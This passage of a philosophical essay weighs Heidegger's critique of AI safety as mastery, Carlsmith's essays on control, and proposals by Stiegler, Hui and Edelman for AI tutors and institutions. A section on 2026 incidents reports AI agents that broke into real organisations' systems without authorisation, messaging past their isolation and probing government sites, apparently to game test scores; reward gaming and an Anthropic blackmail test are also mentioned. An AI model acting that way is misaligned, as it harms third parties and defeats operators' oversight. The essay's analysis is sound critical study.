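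The second premise conflates control of AI with control of the future. A laboratory that confines a dangerous system wants people to keep deciding what happens next, and their decisions are unpredictable. A lifeguard can stop people from diving into the shallow end without deciding how they spend the afternoon. Some researchers do want to determine much of the future, but an engineer can want a reliable off switch without sharing that aim.

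The premise also leaves out the simplest safety policy, which is not to build the system. A company orders nothing when it decides against training a model or while it pauses training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thomson reports that nearly 35,000 people signed the letter and compares it with the 1945 petition in which Leo Szilard and other atomic scientists urged President Truman to show restraint. The army classified that petition as secret. The laboratories did not heed the letter either, and Thomson has little confidence that humanity could suspend or control the new technologies even if it agreed to. Partial pauses by some of the companies in 2026 show that they can at least interrupt their own work.

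A critic could answer that lasting restraint needs enforcement. A worldwide ban on large models would require governments to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and punish cheats, which involves a good deal of ordering. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a ban would be a simple renunciation. But governments can control one material, as they do with uranium, without treating everything else as something to be controlled. The decision not to use a weapon can also spread without anyone imposing it. Thomson credits generations of activists with turning anxiety about the bomb into a broad consensus against using it, although the development of nuclear weapons continues.

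That consensus bears on another of Heidegger's claims, in the passage Seeburger translates, that no commission of statesmen, researchers and technicians can curb or direct the history of the atomic age. If he meant that nobody could master it completely, he was probably right. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of decisions people made. People influenced events without mastering them, which is all that many safety researchers hope to do with AI.

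The conclusion fails even if AI safety extends enframing. A drag on the fever may not treat a patient's infection, but it can keep her alive until a doctor finds a drug that does. Heidegger also held that human action alone could never remove the danger. If so, failing to remove it is not a special defect of AI safety, since philosophy seminars and bans on AI cannot remove the danger by themselves either. Seeburger, who follows Heidegger closely, still says that states should refrain from launching nuclear weapons. He adds that meditative thinking leaves considerations of consequences behind. That may suit reflection, but whoever decides whether to release a model also has to think about consequences.

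Some proposals fit the charge better than others. *Safety without alignment* rejects the "AI-as-slave" paradigm and argues that people should treat intelligent machines as having dignity. An AI would have to recognise by logic alone that it must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own, a principle taken from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Yet the early systems would run in a closed environment where they could only prove theorems, and people would monitor their thoughts, much as parents use a baby monitor. The proposal drops the aim of making AI serve human values but keeps the demand for mathematical certainty, which a Heideggerian would find more revealing than the choice of values.

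The charge that AI safety seeks mastery is strongest against people who conclude that someone or something must control the whole future. One of the most probing discussions of that conclusion is by someone who shares their fear of AI.

### Carlsmith on deep atheism

Joe Carlsmith is an American philosopher who had already written at length about the risk that AI systems might seek power. In 2024 he published a series of essays called "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of what human minds can do. Carlsmith asks what attitude underlies the fear of AI, particularly in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, and where that attitude leads.

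Carlsmith begins *Deep atheism and AI risk* with Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska until one ate him. The film-maker Werner Herzog, who made a documentary about him, thought Treadwell had failed to take seriously "the overwhelming indifference of Nature". Carlsmith uses "shallow atheism" for the belief that no good God made the world. Deep atheism adds a mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence.

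Deep atheists' mistrust of nature starts from the rule that someone who wants to see things as they are can't rule out a possibility because it is too horrible. They then argue from probability. If any of a million people might have committed a murder, it takes evidence to suspect one of them by name. Similarly, if being good means being arranged in some particular way, most arrangements will not be good, and without a benevolent creator we have no reason to expect nature's arrangement to be a good one. Most things will have no particular connection to what we value.

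Carlsmith notes that this depends on what one values. Shaking a box of sand will almost certainly not produce a sandcastle, but the sand is fine as it is for someone who only wants an absence of suffering. Evidence also quickly replaces such starting assumptions. In a footnote, he checks one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples of nature's cruelty, an experiment in which beetles bred for small populations supposedly took to eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith found that, in the paper Yudkowsky cites, these beetles ate fewer of them than the control group did. The mistake suggests that a gloomy outlook can make people careless about evidence, just as a hopeful one can, though it doesn't show that nature is kind.

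The mistrust of intelligence matters more for AI. It rests on the idea, which Gabriel and Ghazavi also use, that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. Some philosophers disagree. They think that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, as it would mathematical truths, and follow them. If they are right, a very intelligent AI may turn out good without any training in values. Carlsmith doubts that they are right, and he points out that an AI could also know moral truths without caring about them.

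Yudkowsky does trust human values, which nature happened to produce. He concludes that unless the future inherits human morality in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future ..." he writes in a passage that Carlsmith quotes.

### From mistrust to control

If only the human heart deserves trust, it is tempting to put everything under its control. Carlsmith examines this temptation in his next essay. He uses the Chinese terms *yang* for activity or control and *yin* for receptivity or letting go, and he thinks deep atheism strongly inclines people towards *yang*.

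His main example is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch stands for competition that nobody coordinates. As in the competitive version of Ellul's thesis, those who hold back lose, and Alexander fears that people will end up sacrificing everything they care about. Alexander's remedy is to install a "Gardener over the entire universe" who would protect human values. Carlsmith replies that such a gardener risks becoming a Stalin. He sees a similar risk in Yudkowsky's idea that someone might have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. (Yudkowsky's illustration is destroying all the specialised chips, though he says that he does not actually advocate it.)

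People have learned to be wary of such plans by trying to fix their spouses, design perfect cities and plan whole economies. The usual reasons for restraint are that we know too little and that somebody else may be wiser. Carlsmith observes that both reasons seem to weaken if you expect AI to make you as intelligent and well informed as you like. Only your values would then distinguish you from other people, and most of us trust our own values.

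People who fear a powerful AI often describe it as voracious because it would seize every resource for its own purposes. Carlsmith warns that such criticism can amount to "lobbing insults at the AI that apply to yourself". In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would want to seize every resource by default, and the humans want the galaxies too. The complaint against the AI is then that it has the wrong values, rather than that it seeks total power.

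He doesn't think this makes the fear baseless. He calls the risk "disturbingly substantial", but he also considers the idea that all capable AIs will converge on dangerous power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the argument, which gives him hope. An agent has little reason to conquer the world if its goals expire next week, or if it gains hardly anything from a second planet once it has the first. Someone who would accept power if it came free of ethical problems is also very different from someone who is actively trying to become a dictator.

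Mistrust supports a universal gardener less than it seems to, because the gardener would also be a product of nature, and others could not inspect its motives. Someone who mistrusts consistently has at least as much reason to divide power. The men who wrote the American constitution had a low opinion of human nature, and they responded with elections, courts and a two-chamber legislature. Carlsmith values such traditions, including pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances. He thinks people lose sight of the lessons of these traditions when they picture the world only as agents competing for resources.

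Carlsmith is equally critical of those who would let competition run unchecked. Some accelerationists, above all the philosopher Nick Land, come close to worshipping whatever proves strongest. Carlsmith calls this a failure of atheism, because they assume that whatever wins must be good. They would have to support even a self-replicating blight if it won.

### What Carlsmith keeps

After several essays on the dangers of control, Carlsmith uses the last one to guard against overcorrecting. He praises seriousness, strength and technology, and he insists that some things, such as smallpox, are simply bad and need no reverence. He argues that it can be right to fight and kill invading soldiers or spreading cancer cells, often before fully understanding them. He quotes Yudkowsky's furious essay on the death of his nineteen-year-old brother and calls it perhaps the best thing Yudkowsky has written.

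Carlsmith is "quite sympathetic" to the deep atheist's view of how far nature and bare intelligence can be trusted, but he rejects the idea that trust settles every other question about how to treat a thing. A hiker who doesn't trust a bear should carry bear spray, but she doesn't have to see the bear's eyes as dead. A father who wouldn't let his five-year-old handle the family's money may still love the child without reservation. Two people can make the same predictions about a danger and still differ in whether they respond with contempt, horror or care.

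Carlsmith illustrates the last point with two writers who thought the universe was indifferent. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft viewed it with dread and thought ignorance was a mercy, while the astronomer Carl Sagan viewed it with wonder. Carlsmith sides with Sagan. For AI, this suggests that a researcher can put strict limits on a system she does not understand while staying open to the possibility that it has its own interests. The less controlling attitudes he defends in the series include gentleness towards beings unlike us and respect for boundaries between people who want different things.

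The distinction between trust and care does not determine how much control is enough. Carlsmith admits that he has left many of the hardest questions open, and says that people need both activity and receptivity, in proportions that depend on the case. His essays won't tell a government whether to permit a particular training run, but they may give it a reason to ask who would hold the power that a safety measure creates, and for how long.

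### Where Carlsmith and the Heideggerian agree

Heidegger and Carlsmith both suspect that a threat can make people want control over far more than the threat. They also think that people need to receive the world as well as act on it, and that someone who only controls will miss something important. Carlsmith describes his deepest experiences of meaning as more like perceptions than projections, an opening to something already there. This is close to Heidegger's meditative thinking. But in these essays Carlsmith works mainly with Yudkowsky, Alexander, Herzog and several novelists and playwrights, so the resemblance is not evidence that Heidegger influenced him.

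Heidegger and Carlsmith disagree about where the urge to control comes from. Heidegger traces it to a way of revealing that governs a whole age and that nobody chose, while Carlsmith traces it to mistrust, which may or may not be justified toward a particular bear, market or machine. If mistrust is the source, evidence can correct it, and a person can control one thing firmly and leave another alone. Carlsmith can therefore reject the universal gardener and still support strict limits on a dangerous AI. The mastery charge, as stated above, does not allow for that combination.

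Heidegger and Carlsmith also differ about death. Heidegger thought that the explosion of a hydrogen bomb mattered little compared with a change in human nature. Carlsmith also cares about wonder and reverence, but he would never say this, because he thinks people who die lose the world in which they could have felt either.

### The incidents of 2026

Since the spring of 2026, AI agents from at least two leading laboratories have reached real organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These cases give concrete examples for arguments about whether to control AI, which can otherwise seem abstract or even, as Azaïs suggests, part of a myth about machines that will one day escape.

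In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. At the end of July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September, Reuters reported a fourth case, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

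These cases refute the claim that loss of control is purely imaginary. Systems did things their operators had not authorised, to people who had not agreed to take part, and some of this went unnoticed for a time. Projection cannot explain an intrusion into somebody's server. Heidegger distinguished fear, which has an object, such as an approaching bear, from anxiety, which has none, and in his terms the staff of Hugging Face had an object to fear.

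But the incidents do not show that AI could or will cause human extinction. The intrusions were limited, and people discovered them and intervened. Showing a risk of extinction would require further evidence about what more capable systems could do and whether people could still stop them. The incidents took place largely in hacking tests, where the agents' task was to break into something, so they are poor evidence that an AI doing ordinary office work would attack anybody. In Anthropic's cases, the people who set up the tests had made mistakes.

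We also can't tell from them what, if anything, the agents wanted. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored. METR inferred this from what the agents wrote and did, and it fits a system that has learned to pursue high scores at least as well as it fits one that wants power. The boat that circled for points in the racing game was doing something similar. As with the blackmail emails in Anthropic's test, the victims need protection whatever the motive.

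A Heideggerian may object, as Ellul's followers could about the pauses, that the laboratories merely answered a loss of control with more control. This is true, but the alternative was to leave the agents running on other people's computers. The more useful question is whether the laboratories, once they have better safeguards, will still ask which tasks they should give such agents at all.

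## What these philosophers propose instead

Schools now have to decide which tasks to give an AI, as the laboratories do with their agents. Suppose a company offers a mathematics tutor to a city with 40 secondary schools. The tutor answers pupils' questions at any hour, sets exercises and gives each pupil a "mastery" score from 0 to 100, which teachers can see. The city can buy the tutor, refuse it or change how schools use it. Heidegger, Stiegler and Hui each have a proposal that bears on this decision.

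### Releasement

Heidegger made his proposal in an address in his home town of Messkirch in October 1955, at a celebration of the composer Conradin Kreutzer. Much of the address is about rootedness. He said that many Germans had been driven from their homes, and that those who stayed were chained to radio and television, which were now closer to them than their own fields. He thought people could keep using technical devices while staying free enough of them to let them go at any time, and he called it foolish to attack technology blindly.

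Heidegger called this attitude *Gelassenheit*, an ordinary German word for composure that medieval mystics such as Meister Eckhart had used for letting go of the world. Translators use "releasement". He also recommended "openness to the mystery", by which he meant staying alert to a meaning in technology that people did not put there and do not yet understand.

A school that followed him would use the tutor but reject the idea that a mastery score defines learning. Pupils would still practise fractions with it, but a teacher would ask a pupil to explain her solution at the board before looking at her score, and would leave the score out of her report. The school could also test whether it can do without the tutor by switching it off for a week each term. If homework and lessons could not continue, the school would know that it had come to depend on the tutor.

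Some of Heidegger's readers have recently turned releasement into questions for institutions that are thinking of adopting AI. They ask how the system presents the people it deals with, whether it treats them mainly as a supply of data, and whether someone who wanted to let people be what they are would accept, change or refuse it. Suppose an AI tutor predicts in September what grade each pupil will get in June. The prediction may be accurate, but a teacher who sees it may stop expecting anything else of the pupil. The school could change the system by keeping the exercises and turning off the predictions.

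These readers also recommend audits, oversight boards and pauses before a system comes into use, but these recommendations don't depend on Heidegger's philosophy. Their more distinctive advice is that an institution may refuse a system even if it works, because some parts of life are better left unmeasured. They admit that the idea of releasement doesn't provide a way to identify those parts.

Heidegger himself doubted that people could bring about releasement by trying. In a dialogue he published with the address, the speakers agree that it lies outside the will, and when one asks what he should do, another tells him to do nothing but wait. A head teacher can't schedule releasement, though she can leave time for lessons in which nobody measures anything. She also can't protect a pupil from a score by having the right attitude to it. If the local college uses mastery scores to admit students,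 the girl at the board has to care about hers.

### The pharmakon as a guide to action

Stiegler pays more attention to colleges, employers and other institutions. In *Bernard Stiegler*, an interview published after his death, Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2024) asked him how to tell a good use of a pharmakon from a bad one. He answered by distinguishing adoption from adaptation. Someone who adopts morphine uses the right dose for a short time to relieve pain, while someone who adapts to it may become addicted. Teachers adapt to the tutor if they drop geometrical proofs because it cannot mark them, and they adopt it if they keep the proofs and set it to ask pupils for a reason at each step.

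Stiegler studied three kinds of "organ" together: those of the body, artificial ones such as tools, and social organisations. On this view, the tutor's effect depends on the pupils' ages and habits, the software, and the rules for homework and exams. In the Turkish experiment, changing the software alone prevented most of the harm. A school could also change the rules, for instance by giving no marks for homework, so that pupils gained nothing by copying the tutor's answers.

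His main test is knowledge, which for him includes practical knowledge, such as how to cook or bring up children. People can turn a poison into a remedy once they know it well. But this test is circular if the only sign of such knowledge is that the remedy worked, because anyone could then blame a failure on the teachers not knowing enough. The city can avoid this by writing down in advance what pupils should be able to do without the tutor, such as solve a linear equation and find the error in somebody else's solution, and testing them on it in June.

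Heidenreich and Weber-Stein suggested that some things are worse than others however people use them, and compared the mass use of the drug khat in Somalia with chamber music in nineteenth-century Austria. Stiegler disagreed, saying that no pharmakon is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb, and that no general framework will supply "ready-made answers". This is reasonable advice about a mathematics tutor, which a school can try in two classes and then withdraw, but not about a companion chatbot that flirts with thirteen-year-olds, because nobody should have to find the right dose of that. Stiegler did allow an expert to say that a thing is too dangerous to use, so his method can include a ban, but the reasons for the ban would have to come from outside it.

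### The contributory economy and Plaine Commune

If teachers are to adopt a tutor instead of adapting to it, somebody has to pay for their time, a cost that a company's sales brochure is unlikely to include. If two teachers in each of the 40 schools spend two hours a week for 36 weeks testing the tutor and changing how it works, that comes to 5,760 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs.

Stiegler proposed a way to pay for such activity across a whole society, which he called the contributory economy. He distinguished employment, which a person does for a wage, from work, which he defined as any activity that develops knowledge. Volunteers who write free software are working in this sense, and so is a grandmother who teaches children to cook. He expected automation to destroy much employment and wanted society to spend part of the gains from automation on work. His model was the French scheme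 for performers and stage technicians, who can draw benefits between engagements if they have been employed for 507 hours in a year. Under a similar contributory income, people would receive money while they developed their abilities but, unlike with a universal basic income, would have to renew their right to it by taking paid jobs that used those abilities.

From 2016, Stiegler and his colleagues tried to put these ideas into practice in Plaine Commune, a group of towns just north of Paris that includes Saint-Denis and has more than 400,000 inhabitants, many of them poor. They planned a ten-year programme in which residents would do research alongside academics. At a public health centre for mothers and small children in Saint-Denis, parents, nursery staff and a child psychiatrist met to study how screens were affecting very young children and what families could do about it. In another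 part of the programme, secondary-school pupils used Minetest, an open-source game in which players build with blocks, to redesign parts of their neighbourhoods.

The workshops were easier to set up than the contributory income, which needs money and legal arrangements that a group of towns can't provide alone. The workshops show that people without scientific training can take part in studying a technology that affects them. It is less clear whether the children benefited, because many accounts of the programme come from people who worked on it, and enthusiasm among participants is weak evidence. One could test this by comparing the speech and screen time of children whose parents joined the health centre's group with those of children on a waiting list.

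If the city with the tutor followed the example of Plaine Commune, it would include parents and pupils in the group that examines the tutor. Pupils know things teachers don't, such as how to get an answer out of the tutor without reading the hint. But the parents who volunteer tend to be those with time to spare, so the city might have to pay people to attend. Stiegler meant his contributory income to solve this problem too.

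### Hui on technodiversity

Pharmacology helps people make good use of a tutor that already exists. Hui asks why every city should have the same kind of tutor. He coined the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture's techniques join its moral order to its picture of the cosmos. One of his examples, in an essay on Chinese thought, is *qi*, the Chinese word for a vessel or utensil. In classical Confucianism, ritual vessels such as bronze wine vessels were essential to *li*, or rites, through which people sought unity between the heavens and human beings.

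Hui thinks that modern technology has brought such traditions into line with a single European history, so that every country seems to be ahead or behind on the same path. He would like to see more "technodiversity", by which he means several technologies with different starting points and aims. Others have begun to apply the idea to AI, as in ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity*, a programme of talks that drew on Mesoamerican and Chinese thought.

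The idea is easiest to see in teaching that does not aim at efficiency. Japanese primary schools teach children to write with a brush, although nobody needs a brush to send a message. A machine tutor that scored each character by its likeness to a printed model might help children write more neatly, but it would miss the posture and attention that many teachers regard as the purpose of the lesson. Teachers who designed a machine around the brush lesson might choose not to have it give scores.

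Hui's most recent writing on education, *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge* (2026), doesn't develop this proposal. In it, he considers the possibility that generative AI will teach in a more personal, patient and informative way than many professors. Universities might then shrink to technical departments that keep the machines running. He concedes that technology is bound to change universities and that they need new rules for exams. But he thinks employment and economic growth are secondary to their real function, which e-flux journal's *Issue 161* (2026) summarises as contesting knowledge and reason through "collective learning, debate, and synthesis".

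He supports this with Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). The universities of Kant's day had three higher faculties, theology, law and medicine, which served the government directly, and a lower one, philosophy, which was free to question them. Kant imagines a member of the public who dismisses the philosophers' chatter and wants to know how to get into heaven after a wicked life, win a lawsuit after breaking the law, and stay healthy after abusing his body. Hui sees the same wishes in the promises people now make for AI, such as graduating with honours without going to class. He wants universities to defend the lower faculty to deepen its conflict with the higher ones, not to remove it. He hopes the conflict will contribute to what Simondon called individuation, the never-finished process in which people and groups take shape, and that this process will stay open to the future.

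A school could act on this more easily than on cosmotechnics. It could have pupils argue in pairs against one of the tutor's explanations each week, and give teachers from other subjects the right to publicly challenge the mathematics department's use of the tutor. The editors of e-flux journal read Hui as finding an absolute limit to rule by AI in "the impossibility of fully automating university education". If education means taking part in an argument, nobody can automate it, because a machine cannot take part on a student's behalf. But students and governments may decide they want only the certificate, in which case the limit would protect very little.

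### Whether similar systems can differ enough

Most large language models now have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of text, much of it in English. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. AI tutors from three companies might therefore differ less than a city choosing among them would expect.

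Language models do preserve some cultural variety. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu and colleagues questioned GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, in Chinese and English. Both models' answers put more weight on the group and on context in Chinese than in English. So one model can reproduce the outlooks of several cultures, at least on a questionnaire.

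This would not be enough for Hui. He has said that a calculable end determines what an AI does when someone asks it for a poem, whereas he finds in Chinese landscape painting a movement towards something incalculable. An AI tutor that still works to raise a score would be the same technology in his sense, even if it spoke perfect Chinese, was trained on Chinese books and had a Confucian manner.

The example of the ritual vessel suggests a solution, because people could use the same bronze and furnace to make either a cooking pot or a vessel for a rite. The ritual vessel belonged to a different cosmotechnics because of its place in a way of life. Similarly, two cities could run the same model and still differ in Hui's sense if one used it to rank pupils and the other to prepare them for a debate. Technodiversity would then be possible with present methods, but the diversity would lie mainly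 in institutions, and Hui would have less reason to ask for different kinds of AI. If he insists that the machine itself must differ, he needs to tell engineers what to train it to do instead.

Governments can also misuse the idea. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", which makes Chinese chatbots different without making them more open to Chinese thought. Hui would not accept this as technodiversity. He attacks nationalist uses of technology, and gives the example of Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, two founders of the software company Palantir, who call for restoring the West through technological power. In Erasmus University's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he also observes that norms differ even within one country. The city's parents would probably disagree about the purpose of mathematics, so the city cannot simply order a tutor that matches a single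 local cosmology.

### Full-stack alignment

Some alignment researchers have raised similar concerns. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still do harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with what other people value. They therefore want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time. Their proposal goes further than pluralistic alignment, which mainly changes the range of views a model can express.

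Their "stack" is the series of levels between a person and the market. Someone who joins a social network wants meaningful connection with others. The recommendation program records this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. In education, political pressure similarly directs attention to standardised test scores, parents and voters then choose between ways of raising them, and nobody formulates the shared goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens.

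Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how engineers and economists represent values. A list of preferences records that a parent ranks one school above another but not why. A written principle such as "be helpful" gives too little guidance. If a pupil asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant could give them, refuse, or explain the ideas, and call any of these helpful. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record how values relate to one another and to the reasons for them, and are meant to separate values from cravings, fashions and slogans.

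In one existing method for this, a language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in making a difficult choice. The considerations that are more than a means to something else count as values. The city could ask parents and teachers what they look for when a pupil is stuck. A teacher might say that she notices whether the pupil can explain what he has already tried. A tutor could look for this too, so her answer is more useful to a designer than a vote for or against AI.

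Deciding what counts as a value is risky because any rule that filters out some answers gives power to whoever wrote it. This applies even though Edelman and colleagues say they want to constrain only the form of values and not to prescribe a single idea of the good life. For example, a mother may say that she cares about grades, which their method would probably class as merely a means. But if a scholarship is her son's only way to university, she has good reason to give grades priority. In a table comparing the approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe their own as "still mostly theoretical".

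They agree with Stiegler that institutions and tools have to change together, and with Hui that no single measure should stand in for everything people care about. They also try to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation, a difference that Stiegler's terms "adoption" and "adaptation" leave rather vague. A Heideggerian would object that they want to make values legible to machines, and that a value in a database is already becoming stock. The objection has some force where officials consult the database instead of the parents, but less where the record helps a parent show that the school has ignored what she said.

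### Attitudes where decisions are needed

The city council has a deadline for voting on the tutor, and a councillor could fairly complain that the philosophers offer her attitudes rather than practical guidance. She can't work out from releasement how many hours a week pupils should use the tutor. Stiegler refuses to give general answers, and Hui doesn't provide a specification that a company could build to.

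A philosopher could reply that how the council frames its choice may settle the result before anyone votes. Suppose pupils who use tutor A average 80% in practice and 50% in an exam without it, while pupils who use tutor B average 65% in both. Tutor A wins if the council asks bidders only for higher practice scores, but tutor B wins if it asks what pupils can do alone. The evidence is the same either way, so whoever wrote the call for bids made much of the decision, perhaps without noticing.

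This is a good reply, but it justifies less than the philosophers sometimes claim. An experienced teacher who had never read Heidegger could have suggested the second question. Even with a better question, the council still has to decide how much to pay, what to do about pupils who have no quiet place to study, and whether a gain for weak pupils makes up for a loss among strong ones. While the council reflects further, a pupil whose parents can't help with algebra goes without help, but a richer family can hire a human tutor.

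The three proposals differ in how well they answer the complaint. Stiegler's is the closest to a procedure. The city would involve the people affected, try the tutor in different forms, and watch what those people can still do without it. Releasement adds the week without the tutor and the option of refusing it. Technodiversity is the least useful of the three to a single city, which buys software from large companies, but it is more useful to a ministry or research council that can pay for something different.

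### Accidents that nobody can learn from

None of the three proposals explains how to prevent a catastrophic accident. In the 1955 address, Heidegger said that the decisive question was now how to tame atomic energy so that it would not break out somewhere and destroy everything, even without a war. He then said that the taming would succeed, and went on to the danger that interested him more. Two years later a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England and spread radioactive material across the country. The release would have been much worse without the filters that the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on, although colleagues thought them unnecessary.

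Stiegler's method depends on trying a thing, observing its effects and changing the dose. He told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that people can often understand the long-term effects of new tools only in hindsight. A school can learn this way from a bad year with a tutor, but humanity could not learn from an accident that killed everybody. Pharmacology would need an extra rule for such cases, such as forbidding a trial until others have shown that people would survive its worst outcome.

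Technodiversity could reduce or increase the risks of AI. If every country relied on one model, a single hidden flaw could affect all of them at once, as one blight ruined potato crops across Ireland in the 1840s, when farmers relied heavily on a single variety. But having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will be careless. If each of ten developers independently had a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 9.6%. Hui doesn't address this trade-off in his case for diversity.

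Hui says in the Erasmus University piece that people cannot outsource judgement to weapons that select targets, or to chatbots that tell them what they want to hear. His reason is that a machine can never be morally autonomous in Kant's sense, because it always follows rules that someone else has imposed. This argument depends on what counts as a machine. In *The Thinking Machine*, a response to Hui, Lee (2026) notes that philosophers since Descartes have used the machine to mark the boundary between mechanical determination and freedom. On that definition, no machine could be autonomous, whatever it did. The operators of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had still lost control of them, even if the agents lacked autonomy in Kant's sense.

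Full-stack alignment could reduce the pressure on companies to release systems too early, if it changed what investors and regulators reward. Edelman and colleagues criticise written principles because nobody can use them to prove that a system will never recommend self-harm. Their own models do not yet provide such a proof, and do not offer a way to contain a system whose training has gone wrong.
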